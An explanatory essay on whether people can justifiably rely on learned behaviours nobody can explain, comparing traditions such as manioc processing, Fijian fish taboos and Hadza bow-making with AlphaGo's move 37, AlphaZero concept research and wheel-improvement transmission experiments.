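# Trusting learned behaviours that neither people nor AI systems can explain

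## What is a learned behaviour that no one can explain?

A learned behaviour is a way of acting that a person, community or machine has acquired from experience or from others, and that is neither innate nor fully specified by a designer. Examples include cooking methods, a nurse's sense of which patient is getting worse, and most of what current AI systems do. Some of these behaviours work well even though the people who rely on them cannot say why. Anthropologists have found such behaviours in traditional societies, and philosophers have long argued over whether a person may rely on something without having reasons for it. The same problem arises with AI because developers train their systems instead of writing the rules, so they have no rule to look up when they want the reason for an output.

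In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day scraping, grating, washing and resting the roots of bitter manioc, a staple crop that can slowly poison people with cyanide if they only boil it. The evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich reports that societies with long experience of the crop show no sign of chronic poisoning, and that people skilled in such practices often do not know how or why they work. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints part of his account.

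The other case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of lines, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues point out in *Machine Culture* that players are traditionally taught to secure territory along the edges early on, and this stone went further towards the centre. One of the English-language commentators said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee left the room, and when he returned he spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

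The game lasted almost five hours. From about halfway, AlphaGo's own estimates put it ahead, according to the American Go E-Journal, while the professional commentators could not tell who was winning. Lee resigned after 211 moves, and AlphaGo went on to win the match by four games to one. Ten years later, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that the unusual stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it about a hundred moves after it was played. But DeepMind made AlphaGo, and a professional who reviewed the game at the time thought that the lead had changed hands several times before the endgame. A win is also better evidence about the player than about any one of its moves.

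Manioc processing is a practice, a way of doing something that people in a community learn from one another and repeat. Move 37 is a single output of AlphaGo's policy. A policy is a learned rule, written down or not, that determines what a person or an AI system does in each situation. AlphaGo has a component called the "policy network", but its policy here includes everything that goes into choosing a move. The rationale of a behaviour is the reason why it works or is right. A practice has causal opacity, in Henrich's sense, when its users cannot readily tell what its steps do or why they matter. The same practice can be more opaque to some people than to others. The manioc routine is opaque to a girl who learns it from her mother, but much less so to a chemist who measures the cyanide left after each step.

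### What an explanation would have to explain

An explanation of move 37 could cover where the move came from or why it was good. Brinkmann and colleagues write that AlphaGo probably developed such moves while playing against itself, but that doesn't explain why this one was good. The rationale would have to be about Go, including which other stones this one supports and what it stops Lee from doing. Fan Hui, a European champion who had been advising the AlphaGo team, had part of this rationale. He found the move strange at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the 18 stones AlphaGo had already played.

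A person can have evidence that a behaviour works without knowing its history or its rationale. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (AI Sensei, 2019) reports that when a later program, KataGo, analysed the same game in 2019, it would have played the same move after first making one other exchange of stones. This is some reason to think the move is sound, though KataGo also learned by playing itself and could share a blind spot with AlphaGo. It doesn't explain why the move is sound. History, rationale and evidence are separate for manioc too: the routine was copied over generations, chemistry explains why it works, and the absence of poisoning is evidence that it does.

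Whether a behaviour counts as unexplained also depends on who is trying to explain it. Practitioners often can't explain what they do. Top Go players frequently say only that a move "felt right", according to Google Arts & Culture. An AI system may have no means of answering; AlphaGo outputs only a move and some numbers. A chatbot will answer the question "why?" fluently, but its answer is a faithful explanation only if it matches what produced the behaviour. An explanation may also come from outside investigators, such as a chemist, a professional replaying a program's games, or a researcher in interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a model's internals how it produces its outputs. AlphaGo's builders knew their training procedure thoroughly and still could not predict its moves. Taken strictly, "no one can explain it" means that all these people and systems fail, and neither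 manioc nor move 37 quite meets that standard.

A behaviour that no one can explain now may be explained later. Research on chess has tested this. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned the game from the rules alone and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for concepts, which they defined as units of knowledge that help with a task. They represented each concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal values, and kept it only if it carried information that human games lacked and a second AI system could learn to use it. They then turned these concepts into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would continue their kingside attack with a rook capture, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's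 moves in sample positions, the grandmasters got better at finding the moves it would choose.

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have some knowledge that people don't yet have but could learn. This seems right for the concepts they tested. But they had filtered the concepts for teachability, so the grandmasters may never have seen the ones that are hardest for humans to learn. Their method can also miss anything that the network does not encode as a simple direction. And finding the right move after seeing examples doesn't show that a player can explain why it is right, although the players' comments did show some understanding of the plans.

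Nobody has shown that a learned behaviour is impossible to explain. Brinkmann and colleagues describe machine solutions that collective human intelligence could not conceive of, but they call this a tentative conjecture. A failed search for an explanation doesn't prove that none exists, because the next search might succeed. Every output of a network has a full explanation in a trivial sense, since one could print each multiplication that led to it, but no person could follow the printout. "Cannot be explained" therefore has to mean that no account exists in terms a person could follow, which is hard to prove.

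### How trial and retention leave the reason out

Cultural evolution is change in practices over generations as people vary them, copy one another and keep some variants but not others. In a hypothetical village, one family lines its grain bin with the leaves of a certain tree, perhaps because it has run out of sacks. The leaves happen to keep beetles away, and in spring the family has more to eat than its neighbours. Some neighbours notice and imitate the family. They cannot tell which of its habits made the difference, so they copy the leaves, and perhaps also the corner where the bin stands and the words the grandmother says over it. Their children learn the whole routine as the way to store grain. Nobody needed to know that the leaves repel beetles, so there was no such knowledge to hand down.

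In Henrich's account of real traditions, people attend, mostly without noticing, to the healthier, more successful and more prestigious members of their community and learn from them. Variants can also spread or vanish by chance, regardless of their merits, a process that researchers of cultural evolution call drift.

A neural network, the kind of program at the heart of AlphaGo and of today's chatbots, gets its behaviour from a different sort of trial. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic. Numbers describing the input, such as the positions of the stones, go in at one end. Each layer multiplies them by other numbers, the weights, adds up the results and passes them on. Out of the far end come numbers that stand for an answer, for instance a probability for each possible next move. The weights start out random and the answers are worthless. Training is the repeated adjustment of the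 weights so that the outputs score better on a chosen measure. The network makes a guess, and the training program computes an error, L, for that guess. For every weight w it then works out whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and moves the weight a little in the better direction:

w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

The last term is the slope of the error with respect to that one weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The cycle then repeats with another example.

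AlphaGo's developers first trained it to imitate people. According to Google's *AlphaGo*, they used 30 million moves from expert games, and the trained network predicted the expert's move correctly 57 percent of the time, against a previous best of 44 percent. Then they had it play against versions of itself and adjusted it to make moves that led to wins more likely. A second network, the value network, learned to predict the winner from a position. In a real game, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, the first network, called the policy network, reduces the number of moves to consider, and the value network estimates how likely each resulting position is to lead to a win. The next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. It started from random play, rediscovered many human strategies and then surpassed them.

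Training produces a set of weights, and no step in it requires or records a reason for the resulting behaviour. When AlphaGo played Move 37, it had an estimate of how likely a human was to play there and another of its own chances of winning. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a reposted press report from Seoul, went further and said the machine knew its move would make no sense to humans and played it anyway. AlphaGo's search through possible continuations comes closer to a reason, since a player can read a line such as "if White answers here, Black goes there". But the evaluation of the position at the end of each line depends partly on the value network, which outputs a number without explaining it. In both training and the village, the behaviour persists, though perhaps no one ever had a rationale for it. Training differs in that a calculation sets the direction of every change,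 and how much the comparison is worth is a separate question.

### Relying on it anyway

Trusting such a behaviour can mean several things, each with a different risk. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that marks suspicious spots on scans. A doctor who looks at a scan herself and then acts on one of the marks is relying on a single output, and a mistake affects at most one patient's treatment. If the hospital lets the system sort all the scans and sends doctors only those it flags, the hospital has delegated a task. Errors can then accumulate between inspections, but the hospital still inspects the system's work. Later the hospital may stop teaching anyone to read scans and stop following up the patients whom the system cleared, which leaves it with no means to check. No one then discovers the errors, and the system's track record, its observed successes and failures under known conditions,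 stops growing.

In Seoul, DeepMind let its program choose every move, and team member Aja Huang placed the stones. The final result of each game was still a check that nobody could remove. A tradition can lose its checks without anyone deciding to remove them, for example when a community no longer remembers any other way of doing the task.

One of the two ways to be justified in relying on a behaviour is to know the reasons for it. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, held that a person who keeps up a tradition without knowing why has only "a dead dogma, not a living truth". Knowing the reasons also lets a person recognise when a behaviour no longer applies. For example, a cook who knows that the long manioc routine removes cyanide knows she can skip most of it for a variety that contains little of it.

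The other way is to have evidence that the behaviour is reliable. The best-known philosophical basis for this is Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman argued that beliefs formed by wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation are unjustified because these processes produce error much of the time, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truth. On his view, called reliabilism, whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process behind it is, and the process need not be perfect. The believer also need not be able to defend the belief. Someone who once had excellent evidence for a fact but has forgotten that evidence may be unable to say why they believe it, and Goldman still counts the belief as justified.

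Goldman was writing about beliefs. Applying his idea to a practice or a policy means replacing truth with success at some aim, which leaves open whose aim it is and how to measure success. A process can also be reliable without anyone having evidence that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) recounts the philosopher Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. Most people feel that Norman is not entitled to this belief. Reliabilists have several replies, but anyone deciding whether to use an AI system is in a position like Norman's until they have some evidence of its reliability.

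Such evidence need not include an account of the mechanism. In an example of Goldman's from the same encyclopedia entry, Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80 percent of her basketball shots. He cannot describe her technique in any detail, but he can conclude that it is fairly reliable because he sees whether the ball goes in. In a case by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and after many such readings she concludes that the gauge is accurate. But she has never checked the tank by any other means, so the readings do not support her conclusion.

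The same track record can also give different success rates, depending on which cases are grouped together. Philosophers call this the generality problem. AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee. In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human, by Google's figures, and AlphaGo lost. Someone deciding how far to trust the program after a very unusual move by its opponent would have had a much shorter and worse record to go on.

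## Do traditional practices work without anyone knowing why?

Unlike AlphaGo's games, a way of preparing food has no score, so testing whether it works means studying its effects on the food or on the people who eat it. Learning whether its users know why it works also requires asking them. Researchers have tried to answer these questions in the Amazon, Tanzania and Fiji, and their results bear on Henrich's general theory of how humans succeeded as a species.

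Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that humans thrive because they inherit know-how built up over generations, not because individuals are clever enough to invent whatever they need. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* recounts his stories of marooned European explorers, who usually starved to death with food all around them. Henrich says local people survive in such places by using knowledge that no individual or group could have worked out in one lifetime. He also argues that because learners often cannot judge what a step is for, natural selection favoured those who trusted what they inherited over their own intuitions. He suggests that some practices, such as a form of divination among caribou hunters, may work only while people misunderstand them.

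Laboratory experiments support the claim about psychology. In the experiments Henrich describes in a text reprinted by the University of Notre Dame, a participant watches someone open a large box to get a toy or a snack, using some steps that appear to do nothing. Children and adults tend to copy these steps, even when alone and even after the experimenters have told them not to. People in the Kalahari Desert do so at least as much as Western undergraduates. Because the extra steps really are useless, the experiments show only that people will copy what they cannot explain. Fieldwork is needed to find out whether such copying benefits them.

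### Manioc

Bitter manioc stores its cyanide in compounds with sugars. *On station trials to investigate options* (Bainbridge, 1997) describes how processing frees it. Breaking up the root's tissue releases an enzyme that splits these compounds, and the products decay into hydrogen cyanide, which evaporates easily.

Tukanoan women wash the grated roots and separate them into liquid, starch and fibre. Grating breaks up the tissue, and washing carries dissolved poison into the liquid. The women then boil the liquid to make a drink, which drives the poison out. They leave the starch and fibre to stand for two more days, which gives the remaining compounds time to break down, before baking them into a kind of bread. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at each stage and found that it fell every time until the amount was negligible, as Mercier and Morin report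 in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* These measurements don't compare families who wait with families who don't, so the claim that the wait prevents disease is an inference from the cyanide it removes.

Henrich asks what would happen if a Tukanoan mother tried to cut the unnecessary steps from the routine. She might decide that it is meant to remove the bitter taste and, by experimenting, find a shorter version that does this with much less work. Even boiling alone reduces the bitterness and prevents immediate symptoms such as vomiting and diarrhoea. She would have more time for her children and see no harm. Years or decades later, her family would begin to develop chronic cyanide poisoning, which can cause swollen necks, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs. Her neighbours could not have warned her, because they all follow the routine and hardly any of them have seen a case. Henrich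 concludes that she would have done better to take the routine on faith.

This mother is hypothetical, and Mercier and Morin doubt that real Tukanoan women need faith. They accept that culture passes on useful techniques that one person could hardly invent, but they reject the claim that people copy opaque techniques blindly, at least as an explanation of manioc processing. The early steps take most of the work and remove most of the cyanide, and anyone can notice that the food is less bitter and doesn't make people sick. The two-day wait still needed explaining, so Mercier and Morin emailed Dufour to ask whether it affected the taste. She replied that fermentation during the wait gives the bread a more sourdough-like taste and a better texture, and that Tukanoans prefer both. People often commented on how well a woman made her bread. The last steps, she wrote, are "costly in time, but not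 effort".

Her answer weakens Henrich's thought experiment. The mother would lose something obvious if she dropped the laborious steps. Dropping only the wait would save her little work, and her family might complain about the bread. A hungry family could still be tempted to skip the wait, and shortcuts in preparing cassava have poisoned people in Africa.

But the practice might have created the taste. Dufour called the preference a cultural one, and Mercier and Morin concede that Tukanoans may have kept up the wait out of conformity and then come to like the result. They propose having people from several cultures taste bread made with and without the wait. If most preferred the fermented bread, the taste could explain how the practice began as well as why it persists. Even if only Tukanoans like it, a woman who waits because she wants good bread isn't copying a step that seems pointless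 to her.

Growers also know a good deal about the poison. *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* reports that the more toxic varieties yield more, and that Tukanoan women choose varieties mainly by the food they intend to make. According to The Conversation's *Cassava*, two researchers who had studied gardens for ten years found that growers along the Amazon in Peru had scores of varieties and sophisticated breeding strategies for managing their toxicity.

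The story of manioc has become a popular warning against trying to improve on tradition by reasoning. Hoffman, in *Reason isn't magic*, calls the comparison unfair because it sets perhaps a day's thought by people with no special training against hundreds of years of trial and error, and uses an example chosen because the harm is so hard to notice. People who tell the story also don't count the hours that the long routine takes. Some readers who discussed his essay online argued that people could have developed the whole routine through observation and deliberate experiment. Badly prepared manioc can make people ill within hours, so growers could have learned that it was poisonous, tried longer treatments and taught their children the ones that worked. Later generations might then have kept the method and forgotten the reasons.

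This is plausible for the early steps. It explains the wait less well, because once the food no longer makes people ill within hours, they can't use that illness to detect slow damage. Still, a cook who knows that a root is poisonous has a motive to process it more thoroughly than necessary. One reader also guessed that Amazonian peoples might have evolved a greater tolerance for cyanide. If so, their good health would be weaker evidence that the processing works, though Dufour's measurements would be unaffected.

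Henrich's case therefore holds in a weaker form than he gives it. The wait removes cyanide, Tukanoans don't know the chemistry, and none of them could easily have observed the long-term health benefit. But they wait for another reason, to make good bread, and that is enough to keep the practice going.

### Hadza bows

The Hadza of north-central Tanzania hunt with bows they make themselves, and more than 95 percent of the men own one. The bows clearly work, since hunters use them to get most of the meat the Hadza eat. When ten Hadza men shot at targets for researchers, their arrows flew at about 45 metres per second, and drawing the bows took a force of around 70 percent of a man's body weight.

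Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood wanted to know how much the makers understand. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports that Harris and Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked each man to predict how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise. One question was about draw weight, the strength of the pull. Raising it makes the arrow faster but the bow harder to draw. Another was about brace height, the distance from the string to the inside of the bow. Raising that shortens the stretch over which the string pushes the arrow, so the arrow leaves more slowly, though the bow tends to be quieter. The researchers compared the answers with what engineers and experimenters have found.

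The bow-makers understood some of these trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Boys start imitating their elders' bow-making at about three, so older men have had decades more practice than younger ones. Yet the older men in the study showed no better understanding. No one stood out as significantly more knowledgeable, and a reputation for making good bows did not seem to depend on exceptional knowledge of how bows work.

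An interview can miss knowledge that people have only in practice. A man might reliably fix a bow that shoots badly and still answer a question about brace height wrongly. With 64 people, the study could also have missed a modest link between age and understanding. The bow-makers also knew a fair amount about their equipment. *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary on the study, concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve without "complete" causal understanding, which is a much weaker claim than that it can evolve without any. Harris doesn't want to choose between the theories that innovation depends on causal understanding and that useful techniques can accumulate without it. He found that bow-makers were more likely to understand some aspects of their equipment than others.

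The interviews can't show what the people who first developed the bow understood. Laboratory experiments in which one person after another adjusts a wheel come closer to showing this. But a Hadza hunter can judge his bow without understanding why it works, because he can see where the arrow goes and whether the animal falls. Women in Fiji avoid a danger that is much harder to observe.

### Fish taboos in Fiji

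On Yasawa Island, reef fish are the main source of protein, and some carry toxins that cause an illness called ciguatera. A microscopic organism that lives among seaweed makes the toxins, which build up along the food chain and reach dangerous levels mainly in large predators. Victims can have diarrhoea, joint pain and tingling skin, and cold water may feel burning to them. The toxins can also harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. In *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) found that 58 percent of 60 randomly sampled adults had suffered fish poisoning at least once.

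The researchers also asked women in three villages which of 17 foods a pregnant woman must avoid. At least 87 percent named each of five foods that can be toxic: moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. When women listed forbidden foods without prompting, most also named red snapper, another well-known carrier of toxins. These foods are prized or ordinary the rest of the time, and the forbidden kinds made up about 17 percent by weight of the recorded spear-fishing catch. No woman listed any of the seven kinds of fish that spear fishermen caught most often.

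To see whether the taboos reduced poisoning, Henrich and Henrich took detailed histories from 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies. When the women were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, their chance of fish poisoning was 7.0 percent a year. It was 4.3 percent during pregnancy and 2.7 percent during breastfeeding. The paper reports reductions of 30 percent for pregnancy and 60 percent for breastfeeding. The 30 percent figure matches the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, when the rate was 4.8 percent. The reduction over the whole pregnancy is nearer 40 percent, but that includes the first three months, when many women avoid all fish because the smell disgusts them.

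On average, a woman spent 2.7 years of her adult life pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos caused the whole difference in rates, the number of poisonings they saved each woman was

2.7 × (0.070 − 0.043) + 4.7 × (0.070 − 0.027) ≈ 0.275

or a little more than one for every four women. That is a modest benefit for the mothers, though it falls at the time when poisoning may do the most harm to a child.

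It is less certain that the taboos caused the difference. Nearly all the women observed them, so Henrich and Henrich had no comparison group without taboos. They instead compared the same women at different times of life, relying on the women's memories. They acknowledge that other changes during pregnancy and breastfeeding could have lowered the poisoning rates. However, women had the fewest poisonings while breastfeeding, even though they craved fish and needed more food then, which supports the taboo explanation. The study did not measure the effect on babies.

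The women's own reasons were partly right. In *Adaptive Taboos*, the supplement to their paper, Henrich and Henrich report that the women agreed the forbidden foods would harm the baby, but agreed little on how. Many women referred to a category called *ika gaga*, or "poison fish", which includes moray eel, barracuda, rock cod and red snapper. They therefore knew much of the rationale for avoiding these fish, since they knew that the flesh could be poisonous and that the taboo protected the baby. They also avoided sharks and turtles, even though they did not count them as poison fish.

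Some of this knowledge could have come from experience, since 68 percent of mothers could name a case or two in which breaking a taboo had harmed a foetus or baby. But many told of the same few incidents, often with different details, and those incidents alone would not have led anyone to avoid rock cod, shark or red snapper. When asked how they had learned the taboos, 77 percent of women mentioned their mothers and only 4 percent direct experience.

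According to Henrich's theory, some women must also learn from people outside the family. If daughters copied only their mothers, mistakes would build up over the generations unless they were harmful enough for natural selection to remove them. In one of the two communities, 23 percent of women said they had learned from "wise women", who have a reputation for knowledge of medicine and childbirth, and 31 percent from other elders. In the second community, no one mentioned wise women and only 8 percent mentioned elders. The main paper gives figures only for the first community. Henrich and Henrich suggest that a resort hotel, which opened in the second community in 1992 and employed about three-quarters of its adults, had changed whom people looked up to, but they say they lack the data to explain the difference.

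About a fifth of the women also gave up freshwater eel during pregnancy, although it isn't toxic. Villagers see it as similar to moray eel, and Henrich and Henrich think some women extended the moray taboo to it. That is an understandable mistake for someone who has learned a rule about eels and cannot test for the toxin.

Taboos of this kind exist in many places, and not all of them protect people. Pregnant Sikuani women in Colombia mainly avoid fish that are large, carnivorous or sharp-toothed, which they associate with illness caused by the spirits that guard water animals. *Fish consumption during menarche, menstruation, pregnancy and postpartum in Sikuani women* raises the possibility of a link with the pesticides and heavy metals that build up in predatory fish. In Komodo District in Indonesia, mothers keep fish from infants for fear of allergies and stomach upsets, and breastfeeding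 women must not eat parrotfish, rabbitfish or shellfish. According to *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children*, these taboos help explain why young children there miss out on nutritious food. In the wet season, 32 percent of mothers ate fish when their child did not. Indonesian mothers pass their taboos on to their daughters much as Fijian mothers do, so how people learn a taboo doesn't show whether it helps them.

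### Spices

Many spices kill bacteria or fungi, and food spoils faster in hot countries. The biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman proposed that people in hot climates came to like spicy food because it protected them from infection. They collected 4,578 recipes from traditional cookbooks around the world. In Henrich's account of their results, the world's most common spices are the most effective against bacteria, and cooks in hotter countries use more of them. Most Indian and Indonesian recipes contain several, while Norwegian ones often have little besides black pepper. Cooks also seem to add spices when they work best. They cook onion and garlic, which keep their effect when heated, but add coriander leaves, which heat might weaken, fresh. Billing and Sherman speculated that healthier families had eaten spicier food and that others had imitated them.

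Lindell Bromham and colleagues reanalysed the evidence in 2021. Their main objection was that neighbouring countries are not independent cases. Thailand and Laos, for example, are both hot and share many culinary habits, so together they provide less evidence than two unrelated countries would. Counting such countries separately can make unrelated things look connected. Countries with many IKEA stores also tend to have many Nobel prizes, because both are concentrated in northern Europe.

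*Neighbours and relatives* (Bromham and Yaxley, 2023) summarises the results when the researchers corrected for this. Hotter countries do use more spices per recipe. But shared ancestry and the distance between cuisines account for more than half of the variation, and once the analysis includes them, neither temperature nor the prevalence of parasites improves the prediction. Spice use was still associated with higher rates of foodborne illness, but national income predicted spice use better, and poorer countries also have more of many other problems. Spice use is even strongly correlated with deaths in traffic accidents, though there is no reason to expect spices to affect them.

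The reanalysis doesn't refute the hypothesis. The average number of spices in a recipe doesn't measure their quantity, for example, and a lot of chilli might kill more bacteria than a pinch each of six other spices. Bromham and Yaxley conclude only that comparing countries gives no convincing reason to believe that infection led people to make spicy food. Their conclusion still removes much of the support for what had looked like one of the best examples of a tradition with a hidden function.

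The spice explanation had seemed so convincing because each part was plausible. Spices do kill microbes, cooks who simply like the taste may well not know this, and people could have spread the habit by imitating healthy families. But none of this shows that spicy cooking prevented much disease, or that people kept it up because it did. Such an explanation is especially hard to challenge because the cooks aren't expected to know why the practice works. If they say they add chilli for the flavour, a believer can reply that they don't know its real function. With manioc, Dufour could measure the poison in the food, and asking about taste revealed a reason that Henrich had overlooked.

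An explanation of a practice's hidden function can be tested if it predicts something that would otherwise be surprising. If danger from microbes shapes cuisines, cooks in places with more parasites should also use more vinegar and alcohol, which kill microbes too. Bromham and colleagues looked for this pattern and didn't find it. Other researchers considered whether spices protect against cancer, because several have anticancer effects. *No evidence that spice consumption is a cancer prevention mechanism* compared spice consumption in 36 countries with rates of digestive system cancers, and almost none of those rates were related to spice consumption.

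## Can a technique improve while its users' understanding does not?

Hadza bow-makers inherited a design that already worked. To watch a technique improve from the start, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Alex Mesoudi and Robert Boyd, who also worked on the Hadza study, ran an experiment with a wheel at the Catholic University of Lille and published the results in 2019. Students stood in for generations, working on the wheel one at a time, and each took over where the last had stopped. Researchers in Lyon and Gothenburg have since repeated the experiment and drawn different conclusions from it.

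### The wheel

The wheel has four spokes at right angles and rolls on its axle down two sloping rails about a metre long. Each spoke carries a weight of about 100 grams that can be set at any of 12 positions, so there are 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements. The aim is to make the wheel descend as fast as possible. Its speed depends on two properties of the arrangement.

One is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to make the wheel spin faster. A weight of mass m at a distance r from the axle adds m × r² to it, so for the whole wheel

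I = I₀ + m(r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + r₄²)

where I₀ is the share of the spokes, the axle and the other fixed parts. Because the distance is squared, small moves matter. The innermost position is 6.5 centimetres from the centre and the outermost 37.3, so a weight at the end of a spoke contributes about 33 times as much as the same weight near the axle. A wheel with all four weights close in picks up speed quickly.

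The other property is the centre of mass, the average position of the wheel's mass. If all the weights are equally far out, it lies on the axle and the wheel is balanced. On a wheel that rolls to the right, setting the top and right weights farther out than the other two puts the centre of mass above and to the right of the axle at the start. As it falls forward, it gives the wheel a better start. If it lies on the wrong side, the wheel may not roll down at all. Moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also raises the moment of inertia, so the best wheels are a compromise. One good solution keeps three weights close to the axle and the top one slightly farther out.

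### Lille

Derex and his colleagues organised 70 students into 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials. In each trial, the student chose the weights' positions on a computer, an experimenter set them on the real wheel, and the screen showed the wheel's speed. The next student in the chain could see the last two arrangements and their speeds. Students' pay depended partly on how well their successor did, so they had a reason to pass on good arrangements.

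After the trials, students took a test of understanding. They saw ten pairs of wheels, five differing in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass, and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. They could answer "wheel 1", "wheel 2" or "no difference", so guessing would give 3.3 correct answers on average.

Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reports that the average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so the chains achieved over 70 percent of the improvement still possible after the first generation. Test scores barely changed, from 4.60 out of 10 in the first generation to 4.47 in the fifth. "They had no clue about why it works," Derex told the magazine. The team had predicted both the rise in speed and the lack of change in scores.

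That is an overstatement, since the students did better than chance. They also tended to put the wheel's centre of mass where it should be, on the axle or above it and towards the slope. Olivier Morin, one of the two researchers who had asked about the taste of manioc bread, told Scientific American that an imperfect understanding of technology is not the same as none. With only 14 chains, the experiment could also have missed a modest rise in understanding. The estimated change in score per generation ranged from a loss of 0.34 points to a gain of 0.25, and a gain of 0.25 would add up to a whole point by the end of the chain.

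### Passing on a theory

People who pass on a technique often explain it too. In another 14 chains, the Lille students also wrote a short theory for their successor, which had to begin "The wheel covers the distance faster when". Speed rose no faster in these chains than in the others. Understanding barely changed, although the last students in these chains scored slightly better than the last students in the others.

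Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 that students inherited, only six covered both properties. Fifteen covered only inertia, 17 only the centre of mass, and 18 neither. Students who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. In the test, they did better on questions about inertia than students without a theory, but worse on questions about the centre of mass. A theory about the centre of mass had the opposite effect. Because the wheel has only two relevant properties, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. Derex and his colleagues doubt this would happen with a device that has many relevant properties, because knowing more about one would hardly make up for knowing less about all the rest.

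The students understood inertia better than the centre of mass, probably because they had built only balanced wheels and so had never seen what an unbalanced one does. Some students who had received no theory also happened to build only balanced wheels, and they too understood inertia better than the centre of mass.

In these chains, though, a student who inherited a theory also inherited wheels built by someone who believed it. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, separated the two by giving each of 160 people one of four theories, chosen at random, without any example wheels. Another 40 people received no theory. One of the theories misleadingly recommended placing the horizontal weights closer to the axle than the vertical ones, which makes use of neither property. Everyone then had five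 trials with accurate feedback, chose a final arrangement and wrote down their own theory. Thirty percent of those who had received the misleading theory repeated it. In the group without a theory, one person had proposed it before the trials, but nobody did at the end. Of those who received the fully correct theory, 45 percent stated it at the end, while nobody in the group without a theory worked it out.

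The people with theories tried as many different arrangements as everyone else, almost five in five trials, but their theories kept them to arrangements that fitted what they had read. Those who had read about the centre of mass built only about one balanced wheel each, while those who had read about inertia built about three. A partial theory could still be useful, since people who knew only about inertia built faster wheels than people without a theory. Those who knew only about the centre of mass did not, because many of them moved it so far out that the wheel failed to complete its first turn.

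The form in which people inherit knowledge also affects how much it narrows their search. *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* reports a related experiment in which people who received a rule of thumb produced more varied solutions than people who received a finished solution. A finished solution is a good starting point, but it doesn't include what its maker learned about where else to look.

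### Lyon and Gothenburg

François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon were already arguing that tools improve because people are good at technical reasoning, the ability to think, often without words, about how physical objects behave. The Lille result seemed to contradict them. They found a possible flaw in the Lille test a few weeks later, as they recount in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. "No difference" was never the right answer, so a student who assumed that all three answers were equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time and been wrong each time.

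This objection explains why scores were low better than why they stayed flat, because the habit would have lowered scores in every generation. If students chose "no difference" for a third of the questions regardless of what they knew, a rise in understanding would still have appeared in the scores, at about two-thirds of its real size. But in a small experiment, that reduction could be enough to hide the rise.

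The Lyon team built their own wheel and wrote two new tests of 24 questions each. Each question had four possible answers, without a "no difference" option. They also tested a control group who had never worked with the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed.

The Lyon researchers also found that people who worked on the wheel alone, with nothing handed down to them, understood it better than people who had not used it. Using a device evidently teaches people something about it. This makes it harder to tell whether later students built faster wheels because they understood more, or understood more because they had better wheels to learn from.

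In a follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, the Lyon group let only partial or degraded information pass along the chains. Both the device and people's understanding of it still improved. If progress depended on exact copying, it should have stalled. The chains also converged on similar solutions. These results suggest that people were working out what was missing.

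*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports the third version, from Gothenburg, which tested 90 people in three groups of six chains. Everyone passed on a theory. In one group, the experimenter also asked people to explain their reasoning between trials, and in another, people passed on their two best arrangements instead of their last two. Neither change made a clear difference. Speed rose by about 0.87 metres per hour with each trial, or about 21 metres per hour over a whole chain. Scores on the ten pairs of wheels from Lille, now without the "no difference" option, rose slightly. The written theories improved more clearly, by about 0.4 points per generation on a scale from 0 to 4, until the fourth person. Their quality fell with the fifth, who knew that nobody would read what they wrote.

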